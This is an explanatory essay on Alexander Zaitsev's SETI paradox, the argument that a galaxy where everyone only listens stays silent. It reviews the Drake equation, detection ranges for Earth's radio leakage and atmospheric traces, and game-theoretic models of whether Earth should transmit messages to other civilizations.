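# Zaitsev's SETI paradox: if everyone only listens, no one is heard

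## Zaitsev's argument and how he reached it

The SETI paradox is an argument by the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev that searching for signals from other civilizations makes no sense if every civilization searches and none transmits. Zaitsev published it under that name in 2006. He took it as a reason for people on Earth to begin transmitting, since they search a good deal and send almost nothing.

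### Background

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, began as a scientific programme with a 1959 paper in *Nature*. The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued that existing radio telescopes could pick up a deliberate signal from a nearby star, if someone was sending one. AIP's *Article spotlight* (2026) explains that the hard part was guessing the frequency, and they proposed the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, which any radio astronomer would know. The American astronomer Frank Drake made the first such search in 1960.

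No one has found a signal or any other trace of another civilization, an absence called the Great Silence. The Fermi paradox is the question of why we see no other civilizations if they are common. In *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space*, Gindilis and Gurvits (2019) use the term only for the narrower puzzle of why there are no alien traces on Earth. Zaitsev used it for the lack of any contact at all, and his explanation mainly concerns the missing signals.

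METI, or messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence, means deliberately transmitting signals for others to receive. Many writers call it active SETI. Zaitsev (1945–2021), who coined the acronym METI, was chief scientist at the Institute of Radio Engineering and Electronics in Russia and spent much of his career bouncing radar off planets and asteroids. He was defending his own practice when he wrote about the paradox. He had helped send the Cosmic Call to four Sun-like stars in 1999, the Teen Age Message to six in 2001, and a second Cosmic Call to five in 2003, all with the 70-metre radar dish at Evpatoria in Crimea.

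His argument runs through the Drake equation. Drake put it together in 1961 to organise the agenda of a small conference, according to CUNY's *The Drake Equation and the Fermi Paradox*, a university textbook chapter. The equation is a plain multiplication:

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

Zaitsev, in *The Drake Equation*, an editorial of 2005, gives the terms roughly as follows:

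- $N$ is the number of potentially detectable civilizations in the Milky Way.
- $R_*$ is the rate at which stars form there.
- $f_p$ is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- $n_e$ is the number of planets per system that could support life.
- $f_l$ is the fraction of such planets on which life does appear.
- $f_i$ is the fraction of living worlds on which intelligence develops.
- $f_c$ is the fraction of those whose inhabitants develop electromagnetic communications technology.
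- $L$ is the time over which such civilizations transmit detectable signals into space.

The factors before $L$ give the rate at which communicating civilizations arise, and multiplying that rate by $L$ gives $N$, the number detectable at any one time. If one civilization arises every ten years and each remains detectable for 10,000 years, then $N$ is 1,000. Nobody knows the real value of $N$. Sixty years after the conference, the SETI League, a membership organisation for people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence, saw real progress only in estimating the fraction of stars with planets and, to a lesser degree, the number of suitable planets.

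### Earlier versions of the idea

Zaitsev had been making this argument for years before he named the paradox. Jones (2002), in *Russian Astronomer Speaks Up for ET*, printed an email exchange in which Zaitsev suggested that a listen-only attitude might prevail throughout the universe and might explain the Fermi paradox. He added that he had already raised the question in his first publication on messaging.

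Two editorials for the SETI League followed in 2005. *Making a Case for METI*, by Zaitsev, Chafer and Braastad, answered the usual objections to transmitting and closed by offering one possible solution to the Fermi paradox. If the SETI leaders of each civilization have frightened it into believing that sending is too risky, we may live in a galaxy where "everyone is listening and no one is speaking". The other editorial added a new factor to the Drake equation and stated an early form of the SETI paradox, that we and other civilizations must "either engage in both SETI and METI, or do nothing".

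In September 2005 Zaitsev presented the full argument at a Russian conference on SETI, and the bulletin of the Special Astrophysical Observatory, which had hosted the meeting, published it the following year. The participants adopted a memorandum, and in its fifth point, as Zaitsev and Churakov quote it in a later Russian research report, they supported METI as an inseparable part of SETI and called for international work to prove it safe. Some historians trace this support back to the Soviet period. According to AIP, engineers at Evpatoria beamed the Morse code for "mir" ("peace" and "world") at Venus in 1962, and the historian Gabriela Rădulescu sees the transmission as part of a Soviet tradition of sending messages into deep space. Whether Soviet researchers were keener to transmit than American ones is still disputed.

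### The 2006 paper, step by step

Zaitsev starts by observing that people persistently search for signals from intelligent life elsewhere, but just as persistently resist any proposal to send their own. He calls this paradoxical, and spends most of the paper working out what would follow if civilisations throughout the universe behaved the same way.

He blames the resistance on "METI-phobia", the fear that a powerful and aggressive civilization will notice a transmission and harm Earth. He traces this fear to the Arecibo message, a three-minute transmission that Drake and colleagues sent from Puerto Rico in November 1974 towards M13, a star cluster some 24,000 light years away. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a Nobel laureate, protested. *What If We Succeed?* (Sullivan, 1979) reports that Ryle opposed any attempt at direct contact without international agreement, perhaps through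 the International Astronomical Union, because no one could be sure that "they" would be friendly. David Darling's *opposition to CETI* says Ryle asked the union to condemn such attempts outright and warned that any creatures out there might be "malevolent or hungry". Drake replied that it was too late to worry, since television and military radar had already revealed Earth's presence.

In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (October 2006), Zaitsev says Ryle proposed a ban on all messages, which goes further than the prior agreement that Sullivan describes. The difference matters a little, because a rule of "not without consultation" would still let a civilization transmit eventually. Zaitsev also took the fear behind the request to its limit, arguing that if nobody can judge the true nature of distant strangers, a cautious civilization should not even answer a message it has received.

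Next comes the new factor. Zaitsev inserts $f_m$, the METI coefficient, into the equation:

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot f_m \cdot L$$

It stands for the fraction of civilizations able to communicate that deliberately send interstellar messages. His 2005 definition also describes these civilizations as having a "clear and non-paranoid planetary consciousness", so it includes a judgment of those who oppose sending.

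Zaitsev estimated $f_m$ from the one civilization he could observe, our own. He counted four messages sent by 2006, one of 3 minutes from Arecibo and then three of 960, 366 and 900 minutes from Evpatoria, for a total of 2,229 minutes, or about 37 hours. He compared this with several years of accumulated searching. A single year contains 8,760 hours, so the ratio of sending to searching is well below the one percent that Centauri Dreams' *SETI's Paradox and the Great Silence* (2006), a summary written when the paper appeared, gives as his upper bound.

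Zaitsev then argues in the 2005 editorial that anyone who rejects an anthropocentric view should assume that minds on Earth do not differ essentially from minds elsewhere. If so, other civilizations also search far more than they send, and $f_m$ is small everywhere. If the opponents of transmitting are also right, and their reasons would persuade any intelligent species, then every civilization decides to keep quiet, and both $f_m$ and $N$ tend to zero.

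Zaitsev concluded that SETI makes sense only in a universe where intelligent beings feel a need to transmit as well as to search. He also adapted the best-known sentence of Cocconi and Morrison, who ended their 1959 paper by saying that the chance of success is hard to estimate but is zero for those who never search. Zaitsev replaced searching with transmitting. In the blunter *Searching for Extraterrestrial Idiots?*, Zaitsev (2006) presented the same inconsistency as a joke: if only idiots transmit, then the people who search are looking for idiots.

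Viktory Shvartsman, an astrophysicist who led a Soviet SETI search for laser signals until his death in 1987, had objected that sending brings the sender no knowledge, whereas searching might. Zaitsev's answer was that the receivers learn something, because a message is meant to tell them that they are not alone. He accordingly distinguished METI from "active SETI" in a strict sense, meaning transmissions intended to draw a reply. This concedes Shvartsman's point more than it refutes it, since the sender still learns nothing from sending.

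The sender may hope for a message from somebody other than the civilization it addressed. Because signals take decades or centuries to cross between stars, Zaitsev expected contact to be mostly one-way. The civilizations we address would receive our messages, and any we received would come from others that happened to address us. He had told Jones in 2002 that any message reaching Earth would come from a correspondent other than the ones he had written to. On this view, interstellar communication is more like leaving letters for strangers than having a conversation, and it works only if enough civilizations keep sending.

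### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 communicating civilizations, as above, and only $f_m$ is still unknown. The Galaxy has on the order of 100 billion stars.

| $f_m$ | Civilizations that send ($N$) | Stars per sender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 billion |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100 billion |
| 0 | 0 | no sender exists |

At 0.1, a search is hard but there is something to find. At 0.001, there is only one target in the Galaxy. At zero, the other factors don't matter, because even a million civilizations would send no messages.

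A small $f_m$ is therefore not enough for Zaitsev's conclusion. His 2005 estimate of 0.01 would leave ten senders out of 1,000 civilizations and 10,000 out of a million. A small $f_m$ makes the search hopeless only if the other factors, which nobody knows, are small too.

### Testing the derivation

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate from Earth, because it treats a ratio of hours on one planet as a fraction of civilizations. It also shouldn't include the hours spent searching. If astronomers had never built a SETI receiver, the ratio of sending to searching would be infinite, yet no more signals would have left Earth. The relevant quantity for a distant listener is the share of time someone spends transmitting. On Earth, that was 37 hours in the 32 years from 1974 to 2006, or about 0.013 percent. This figure describes a single sender, so if it belongs anywhere in the equation,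 it belongs with $L$.

The result also depends on what one counts. In 2005 Zaitsev got 0.01 by dividing one METI programme, at Evpatoria, by about 100 SETI programmes. If he had counted the four messages separately, he would have got 0.04. Comparing hours of operation would give a figure well under 0.01. None of these numbers measures the quantity he defined, so there is no reason to prefer one.

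A low ratio also doesn't show that fear is the cause. Listening needs only a radio telescope, but sending needs a powerful transmitter. In 2006 Zaitsev listed just three radars as the most powerful on Earth, and astronomers need the same instruments to track asteroids. A reply from 100 light years away would arrive two centuries after the message was sent, which might put off a sponsor who had no fear of aliens. There is also some evidence against a general aversion to sending. Zaitsev and colleagues cited an informal poll on the website of SETI@home, a volunteer computing project, in which 78 percent of respondents wanted Earth to send a signal. Visitors to that site aren't a representative sample of humanity, but the poll fits their complaint that the resistance came from the leaders of SETI, a much narrower group than "terrestrial consciousness".

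The sample also has only one member, Earth. It gives $f_m = 1$ if Earth counts as a sending civilization and 0 if 37 hours of transmission is too little to count, so it cannot give one percent. Zaitsev's assumption that Earth is typical might even count against his argument. People on Earth did transmit, despite Ryle and the SETI leaders, so if Earth is typical, a few people on other planets presumably do the same. That would be little help to a searcher, though. The three Evpatoria messages of 1999 to 2003 went to fourteen stars for between one and four hours each, and a listener anywhere else would have had almost no chance of noticing them.

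The equation itself has a different problem, because $L$, as Zaitsev quotes it, already measures how long civilizations transmit *detectable* signals. If those signals include radar and television, a civilization that never sends a message can still be detectable, but multiplying by $f_m$ excludes it. If they include only deliberate messages, a civilization that sends none has an $L$ of zero, and $f_m$ excludes it a second time. The first reading is likelier, and under it $N$ counts only civilizations that signal deliberately, rather than all the detectable ones Drake meant to count.

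Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, instead collapses all of Drake's factors into one, the fraction of technological life that is detectable by any means. In National Geographic's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon says that proposed amendments to the equation tend to slice the variables differently or ask a slightly different question. Zaitsev's amendment asks a different question, "How many civilizations are sending messages?" It is a good question, but an answer of zero shows only that a search for messages will fail, not that every search will.

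Most of this does not affect the conditional claim, because that claim does not depend on the one percent figure. If no civilization sends messages, nobody will receive any, whatever the ratio of hours on Earth. Looking back in *Rationale for METI*, Zaitsev (2011) used the word "paradox" only for the lopsided effort, the passionate wish to receive while giving nothing, and called the silence of the universe its "trivial consequence".

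"Trivial" is a fair description of the argument, and the word "paradox" can mislead, because a universe full of listeners contains no contradiction. Its inhabitants' beliefs and policy are consistent, but listening works only if somebody else sends. Game theorists call this a coordination failure. Two people who each sit at home waiting for the other to telephone are in the same position, and one call would be enough. The 2005 slogan that both sides must search and send or do neither is therefore stricter than contact requires. A single discovery needs only one civilization that sends and another that listens in the right direction at the right time. The slogan also doesn't specify which of them should go first.

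## Whether a universe of listeners would look empty

Even if no one sends messages, searchers may still find signs of technology. Radar and broadcasting leak radio waves into space, and industry changes the gases in a planet's air. Astronomers call any detectable trace of technology a technosignature, whether or not someone meant it as a message. In *The SETI Paradox*, Zaitsev left out unintended traces when he wrote that a universe of searchers without senders would contain only natural objects to find.

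### Cortellesi's continuum

In *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, Cortellesi (2020) extends the argument to everything that might reveal an inhabited planet, and places it all on one continuum. It begins with biosignatures, signs of life such as atmospheric ozone, which Earth displayed for billions of years before anyone built a radio. Next come unintended technosignatures, such as pollution, city lights and leakage, and then deliberate messages, which Cortellesi argues differ from the rest only in degree. An astronomer who finds signs of life on a planet also has a reason to check it for signs of technology.

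In Zaitsev's version, a civilization must transmit to take part in contact, whereas Cortellesi argues that its traces can give it away unless it suppresses them. A search would then be pointless only if every civilization hid its traces. Cortellesi considers this absurd as a policy for Earth, because we would have to eliminate telltale industrial gases, darken our cities and, in the extreme case, disguise the light that plants reflect.

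Cortellesi is right that a planet can stop sending messages without becoming invisible. But if civilizations leave traces too faint for their neighbours' telescopes, they all go unnoticed without choosing to hide. Ozone doesn't solve this, because it is evidence of life but not of radio technology. Cortellesi also holds that detectable traces imply an intent to signal, which stretches the word "intent" a long way, since people don't burn coal in order to be noticed from another star. Whether the continuum rescues the search depends mostly on how far away the traces can be detected.

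### How far Earth's traces carry

In *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025), Sheikh, Huston and colleagues calculated how far away astronomers with Earth's instruments could detect a copy of Earth. They required a signal five times as strong as the noise. For radio, they assumed an hour of observing with the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a set of dishes under construction in South Africa. For air pollution, they assumed 300 hours with the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA is planning.

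| Trace of Earth | Maximum distance (light years) |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| Deep Space Network (NASA's link to its spacecraft) | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

Only planetary radar, which astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids, carries across a sizeable part of the Galaxy. The figure for nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from engines and power stations, assumes a cloudless planet and the peak concentration of 1980. Concentrations have since fallen by at least half.

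The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, slightly too far for observers there to detect our mobile networks. The real margin is probably wider, because the formula that Sheikh and colleagues use, with the inputs they state, gives a range of about 0.8 light years for mobile networks instead of 4.0. The same formula gives about 83 light years for the Deep Space Network and reproduces their radar figure. They took the networks' power from *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur, 2023), which estimated a peak of about 4 gigawatts. Observers ten light years away, using the completed SKA for several hours, could detect mobile towers only if the towers were about 75 times as powerful.

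Estimates for other kinds of leakage disagree. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (2025) puts the range of a typical, rather than the most powerful, transmission to a spacecraft at about 23 light years. The Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025) announced preliminary results suggesting that a large present-day telescope could detect the combined signal of the world's airport radars from 200 light years away. Sheikh and colleagues had ranked radars of this type below the Deep Space Network, which would put the radars' range under 65 light years. The full airport study was still in preparation in May 2026, so it is too early to say which estimate is right.

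Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, considered the combined emission of a planet's phones, radars and satellites. He found that the SKA, linked with other telescopes and observing for around 1,000 hours, could detect a civilization that leaks about a thousand times as much as ours out to some 330 light years. Range grows with the square root of power, so the same observation would detect Earth's present leakage only out to about ten light years, a distance that includes a handful of stars.

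Deliberate messages don't necessarily carry further. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, analysed the Cosmic Call that Zaitsev sent in 1999. A dish like the one that sent it could read the message from at most 3 light years away, but the nearest target was 32 light years away. The same dish could detect the signal from 108 light years away by adding up the energy of a four-hour transmission, but doing so would destroy the content.

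### Whether Earth is already visible

Some supporters of transmitting argue that Earth has already given itself away, so silence protects no one. In 2006 Zaitsev pointed to the dozens of American and Russian radars that had watched for missiles around the clock since the early 1970s. He expected a powerful, aggressive civilization to find us through these radars first. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same paper that a universe without senders holds only natural objects to discover. If other civilizations can detect our missile radars, someone should in principle be able to detect theirs. Zaitsev could answer that powerful civilizations have better telescopes than we do, and he did write that civilizations like ours would need a targeted message to find us.

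A year later, Zaitsev treated planetary radar differently. In *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages* (2007), he reported that none of 1,223 radar transmissions had hit the habitable zone of a catalogued star. He concluded that civilizations near stars were very unlikely to notice our radar, and thought the same geometry might explain why we have never noticed theirs. He set aside searching for leakage as "exotic". The radar result is weaker than it looks, though, because a beam keeps going after it misses the nearby stars. If stars are as dense farther out as they are near the Sun, the patches of sky that the beams crossed should contain thousands of stars within 1,000 light years.

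In *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization*, Zaitsev (2008) compared radar with messages. He counted about 1,400 sets of radar transmissions and 16 sets of messages. The radar had covered 2,000 times as much sky and run for 500 times as long. He multiplied the two figures and concluded that a hostile civilization was a million times more likely to detect the radar. He argued that anyone afraid of detection should therefore ban radar astronomy first. Since Earth needs radar astronomy to track dangerous asteroids, he called the debate about the danger of messages meaningless.

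Multiplying the two ratios is a mistake, because each applies to a different kind of observer. Someone who watches Earth continuously only needs to be somewhere a beam has swept, which gives radar an advantage of 2,000. Someone who looks at a random moment has to be in the beam at that moment. The beams are about equally wide, so the advantage is then the ratio of hours, 500. Radar still has a large advantage for an observer at a random place in the Galaxy. But by Zaitsev's count the beams had covered only about 0.2 percent of the sky, so observers elsewhere have had no chance to see them.

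All three radars in his count have since stopped working. Arecibo collapsed in 2020. *Ukraine destroys giant radio telescope used by Russian military* describes a drone strike on the Evpatoria dish in August 2025. The Goldstone dish in California has been offline since an accident that September, according to Foust's *Deep Space Network antenna mishap blamed on poor training and procedures* (2026). JPL's *DSN Assets and Capabilities* (2026) estimates that it will return to service in May 2028.

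The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin is a leading critic of unannounced transmissions. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he calls the claim that Earth is already visible the "Barn Door" excuse, after the saying about closing the barn door once the horse has bolted. He grants that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for more than a billion years, and infers that probes built to destroy every living planet probably don't exist. But he does not accept that anyone has noticed our technology. He cites a calculation by Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, an opponent in the debate, that even the television and radar of the 1980s could be detected very far away only by enormous antennas fixed on Earth.

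Brin also objects that people who transmit want to change something, so they can't logically claim that the change has already happened. This works against anyone who says that everybody out there knows about us, but less well against Zaitsev, who thought that dangerous civilizations could find us anyway and ordinary ones could not.

Billingham and Benford's calculations support Brin. A large telescope such as Parkes in Australia could not pick up our television signals even from the nearest star. Cold War over-the-horizon radars were easier to detect, but newer ones spread their power over many frequencies. Billingham and Benford estimated a one in 500,000 chance that Arecibo's radar, in its most detectable mode, would reach any of the roughly 2,000 Sun-like stars within 100 light years, and they considered that figure an overestimate.

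They also quote Shostak on both sides. In 2010 he wrote that aliens within a few hundred light years could find us with an antenna the size of Chicago, and in 2011 that it was unrealistic to treat leakage as an automatic reply from Earth. The two statements are compatible if few civilizations have such an antenna. Billingham and Benford priced it at $60 trillion, but they used an area of 24,800 square kilometres, which must be the whole metropolitan region. The city covers about 600 square kilometres, so the price would be roughly $1.4 trillion. That is still far more than any science budget on Earth, though a civilization thousands of years older could perhaps afford it.

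The farther away leakage can be detected, the less Zaitsev's paradox matters, because searchers can find civilizations that never transmit. The case for keeping quiet also gets weaker, because quiet planets are detectable anyway. If leakage is faint, a galaxy full of listeners does look empty, and each of them would lose some concealment by transmitting. Zaitsev's paradox requires leakage from other planets to be faint, but his reassurance about transmitting requires Earth's leakage to be detectable. Brin, Billingham and Benford argue that Earth's leakage is faint, but this supports the premise of the paradox.

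The paradox can be resolved because visibility depends on who is looking. An antenna with a hundred times the area has ten times the range and can search a thousand times the volume. Older civilizations with larger antennas might therefore see us even though we can't see our equals. If so, Zaitsev is right that we need senders to find anyone like ourselves, and that silence is poor protection against the civilizations people fear most. Silence would still hide us from civilizations between those and our own level. The present figures are fairly consistent with this explanation, although the airport result would weaken it if it holds up.

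### What searches have ruled out

Most radio searches look for signals only a few hertz wide. Garrett explains that the narrowest natural radio sources are wider than 500 hertz, so anything narrower stands out as artificial. But the software discards broadband leakage as noise, and no one has yet set a direct limit on how common such leakage is. The searches so far have mainly tested for powerful, deliberate beacons, which Zaitsev suspected nobody builds.

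Even for beacons, a search that finds nothing rules out only persistent transmissions from the stars observed, at the frequencies observed, and only if the software could have recognised them, according to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025). A civilization that saves energy by sending each planet a short "ping" once a year or once a century, as Brin suggests, would probably escape notice. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, lists leakage as a target, such as spillover from signals sent between planets in a civilization's own system. The Great Silence is so far good evidence against bright, constant beacons at the stars astronomers have checked, but very little evidence about anything fainter.

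### Universal listening and the Fermi paradox

Brin argues that any explanation of the Great Silence must still work when some civilizations are exceptions to it. If 99 percent of civilizations lost themselves in virtual reality and never left home, the remaining 1 percent could still colonise the Galaxy, and we would see them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes a similar point about theories in which all civilizations hide or destroy themselves. The mechanism has to be extremely reliable, because one that works on 99 percent of civilizations is nowhere near enough.

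The same test applies to universal listening. Suppose $M$ civilizations are within range and each decides independently to send with probability $p$. The chance that none of them sends is

$$P(\text{silence}) = (1-p)^M$$

With $p = 0.01$, close to Zaitsev's estimate of the fraction that send, the results are:

| Civilizations in range ($M$) | Chance that none sends |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
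| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A strong reluctance to transmit is therefore a reasonable explanation for silence if we have few neighbours, but a very poor one if we have many. With 1,000 neighbours in range, $p$ would have to be about 0.0007 or lower for silence to have at least a 50% chance.

This assumes that we would notice any sender. Suppose instead that only one sender in a hundred transmits towards us while we are listening. The chance of hearing nothing from 1,000 civilizations then rises to about 90 percent. Exceptions matter less here than in Brin's example because colonists multiply and a lone transmitter does not. But the silence is now explained mostly by the fact that we would miss most senders, and it no longer matters much whether everyone else is only listening. Universal listening also does not explain why we see no probes or colonies. Brin cites calculations that self-copying probes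 could reach every star in the Galaxy within three million years, and a civilization could launch them without sending a message.

The numbers change completely if the civilizations' choices share a cause. Let $c$ be the probability that some common factor keeps all of them quiet, and let them choose independently otherwise:

$$P(\text{silence}) = c + (1-c)(1-p)^M$$

If $c$ is 10 percent, the chance of silence among 1,000 civilizations is also about 10 percent, over 2,000 times higher than before, and it stays at 10 percent or above however many civilizations there are. A shared cause could therefore make the explanation work, but its proponents would have to identify the cause and show why it never fails. It has already failed on Earth, where Zaitsev and others did transmit. Brin expects private individuals to own lasers that are detectable across many light years within a decade or two.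 The cause would then have to stop everyone from transmitting, not only governments.

Sandberg and colleagues doubt that we know enough about alien motives to posit such a cause, and argue that we don't need one. In their example, the chance that a civilization arises at a given star is the product of nine unknown factors. If each factor is exactly 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. If each factor could instead lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is the same, but the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, because a few very small factors can make the product tiny. When they recombined published estimates for the Drake equation in a similar way, they got about a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

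An empty galaxy is thus a serious alternative to a galaxy of listeners, and we can't tell them apart from silence alone. The case for listeners requires a reason not to transmit that would apply to nearly every civilization. Zaitsev proposes fear. A more ordinary reason is Shvartsman's objection that the sender learns nothing, which would be equally true on other planets.

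## Who has a reason to transmit first

Zaitsev's argument shows that contact needs a sender, but not that the sender should be Earth. His 2011 paper includes the line "someone has to make the first move", but every civilization could agree with that and still wait for another to do it. The paradox gives Earth a reason to transmit only with a further premise.

### The missing premise

One possible reason to transmit first is that somebody might reply. Douglas Vakoch, a long-standing advocate of transmitting, argues in Cato Unbound's *The Importance of Active SETI* (2014) that other civilizations may be waiting for us to make contact. He draws on the zoo hypothesis, the idea that aliens know about us but keep quiet to avoid interfering. Their rules might forbid contact with a planet that only leaks radio waves but allow a reply to one that addresses them. Vakoch also thinks an older civilization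 would be better at deciphering our message than we would be at deciphering theirs. That would be a reason to transmit first even if many other civilizations were already transmitting, so it doesn't depend on the paradox.

A reconstruction of this premise as a sum makes clear what it requires. Let $p$ be the chance of a reply, $\rho$ the value of two-way contact, $c$ the cost of sending, and $h$ the chance that the message brings a disaster costing $e$. Sending is then worthwhile if

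$$p\rho > c + he$$

If $c = 1$, $\rho = 200$ and $e = 1000$, then $p$ only has to exceed 0.5 percent when there is no danger. A one percent chance of disaster raises the requirement to 5.5 percent. None of these numbers come from the paradox, which may even be a reason not to send. If other civilizations are silent out of fear, many of them will be too afraid to answer. Zaitsev did not rely on getting a reply.

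Another possible reason to transmit first is fairness to other listeners. Vakoch complains that people talk about joining a "Galactic Club" but never about paying dues. An earlier paper, *Metalaw as a Foundation for Active SETI* (Vakoch, 2007), cites the lawyer Ernst Fasan, who held that one race should help another as a matter of ethics, though not of law. Vakoch suggests that even a young civilization has something to give, because older ones may rarely hear from anyone so new and vulnerable.

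Under a common principle of fairness, people who benefit from a shared effort should contribute to it. Applying this principle to SETI is again a reconstruction, and it fits the paradox badly because Earth has received no signals, and if everyone only listens, there is no shared effort to join. Generosity is a better reason to transmit, since a message could benefit a listener who gave us nothing, but it applies whether or not others are transmitting.

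Some SETI researchers think it is fairer for older civilizations to transmit first. *What If Everybody Is Listening And Nobody Is Transmitting?*, a SETI Institute column, reports that participants in workshops held at the institute between 1997 and 1999 advised against transmitting for at least two decades. The Harvard physicist Paul Horowitz argued that any civilization we detect will almost certainly be older than ours and will have made contact with others before. Sending is also harder than listening, so the column concludes that the older civilizations should do it.

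This rule would resolve the paradox if everyone followed it. Newcomers would listen, and older civilizations, such as one that had used radio for a million years, would transmit. Vakoch answers that the older ones may not transmit as they should, because the young have more to gain from contact. The column also concedes that our searches will fail if no older civilization exists, and that humans might one day have a responsibility to transmit for those who come later.

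A stranger premise is that Earth's choice is evidence of what other civilizations choose. Zaitsev used Earth's record to estimate what others do. His reasoning could be extended to say that civilizations like ours face the same choice for the same reasons, so if we decide to send, many of them probably do too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this correlation is a reason to send. Our message cannot cause anyone else's, and a signal that arrives tonight from 500 light years away left five centuries ago. Causal decision theorists would therefore ignore the correlation, while evidential decision theorists would count it in favour of sending, by an amount that depends on how alike the civilizations are.

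Shostak, in *The Case for Transmitting to Space*, argues that our silence is evidence about the silence of other civilizations only if our motives are widely shared, and he considers most of them local. Earth's researchers have small budgets, and some want to learn the galactic conventions before transmitting. Fear might be more common, but an advanced civilization could put its transmitters far from home. Zaitsev can't easily accept this reply, because his explanation of the silence requires the motives to be widely shared.

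### De Vladar's games

Game theory can help test whether a civilization gains by sending. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good for the players.

de Vladar (2012), in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, modelled contact as a game between Earth and one other civilization. Each can only listen, which is free, or listen and also send, which costs $c$. Detecting a signal is worth 1. In two further versions, mutual contact is worth $\rho$, and in the hostile one a sender whose target stays silent also loses $e$ through exploitation. The table gives Earth's payoffs, and the other side's are the mirror image.

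| Choices | Basic game | Friendly game | Hostile game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both only listen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earth listens, they send | $1 + c$ | $1 + c$ | $1 + c$ |
| Earth sends, they listen | $-c$ | $-c$ | $-c - e$ |
| Both send | 1 | $\rho$ | $\rho$ |

In the basic game, Earth does better by listening, whatever the other civilization does. If it is silent, listening gives Earth 0 and sending gives $-c$. If it sends, listening gives $1 + c$ and sending gives 1. The other civilization reasons in the same way, so both listen and neither hears anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

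De Vladar gives a listener who detects a signal $1 + c$, which includes credit for the money saved by not sending. The credit doesn't change which choice is better for Earth, since sending is worse by $c$ either way. But it makes mutual sending look better. Without it, two senders would get $1 - c$ each and be better off than two silent listeners only if sending costs less than a detection is worth.

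Unlike a telephone caller, the sender here spends resources and gets nothing back, because the other side's choice doesn't depend on whether it receives the message. This is Shvartsman's objection expressed as a payoff table.

The friendly game can have a second equilibrium. If both sides are sending, Earth gets $\rho$, and it would get $1 + c$ by falling silent. Mutual sending is therefore stable when $\rho$ is greater than $1 + c$. De Vladar requires only that $\rho$ exceed 1, which is not enough. With $c = 1$ and $\rho = 1.5$, Earth would gain by falling silent, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When $\rho$ exceeds $1 + c$, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each side does best by matching the other. Universal silence and universal sending are then both equilibria, and universal sending is the better one.

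The same condition undermines de Vladar's description of the hostile game as a prisoner's dilemma with silence as its only equilibrium. That description is correct only if $\rho$ is less than $1 + c$. With $c = 1$ and $\rho = 200$, a sender's payoff would drop from 200 to 2 if it fell silent while the other side kept sending, so mutual sending is also an equilibrium. De Vladar assumes that two civilizations that have both revealed themselves would settle into something like a cold war and share only limited information. On that assumption, a hostile civilization exploits Earth only if it keeps quiet.

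### How many others must be sending

Earth doesn't know which game it is in. De Vladar lets $r$ be the share of civilizations that are friendly and $q$ the probability that another civilization sends. Sending and listening have equal average payoffs when

$$q^* = \frac{e(1-r) + c}{e(1-r) + \rho - 1}$$

Earth should send if $q$ is above this threshold and only listen if it is below. (One of his tables multiplies $e$ by $r$ instead of $1 - r$, but the formula is correct.) With $c = 1$, $\rho = 200$ and $e = 1000$, the values he uses for illustration, the thresholds are:

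| Share of civilizations that are friendly ($r$) | Share that must already send ($q^*$) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.72 |
| 0% | 0.83 |

If every civilization is friendly, Earth should transmit once one in 200 is sending. If one in ten is hostile, Earth should wait until about a third are sending. The threshold rises this much because $e$ is five times as large as $\rho$.

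If everyone only listens, $q$ is zero. Sending then gives $-c - e(1-r)$, which is a loss for every value of $r$, even if all civilizations are friendly and two-way contact would be enormously valuable. In de Vladar's model, the silence Zaitsev describes is therefore a reason for Earth to stay silent.

De Vladar nevertheless supports METI. He treats $q$ and $r$ as unknown and gives every value between 0 and 1 the same probability. This assumes that, on average, half of all civilizations are already sending, so his recommendation does not address the paradox's scenario, in which everyone only listens.

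From these assumptions he derives a frequency for sending, $F_B$, the fraction of the stars we search to which we should also send a message:

$$F_B \approx \frac{2(c+1)}{e}$$

He estimates $c + 1$ at 0.1 to 1 billion euros and the cost of exploitation at about 10 trillion dollars, ten times a common estimate for the Iraq war. Under the rule, 10 to 100 of every million stars searched should then get a message. This assumes that every star has a civilization, and correcting for that leaves him with a couple of messages. Ten trillion dollars is a low estimate for a danger that he says includes attack and enslavement. If the loss were a hundred times greater, at most one star per million would get a message under the rule, even before the correction.

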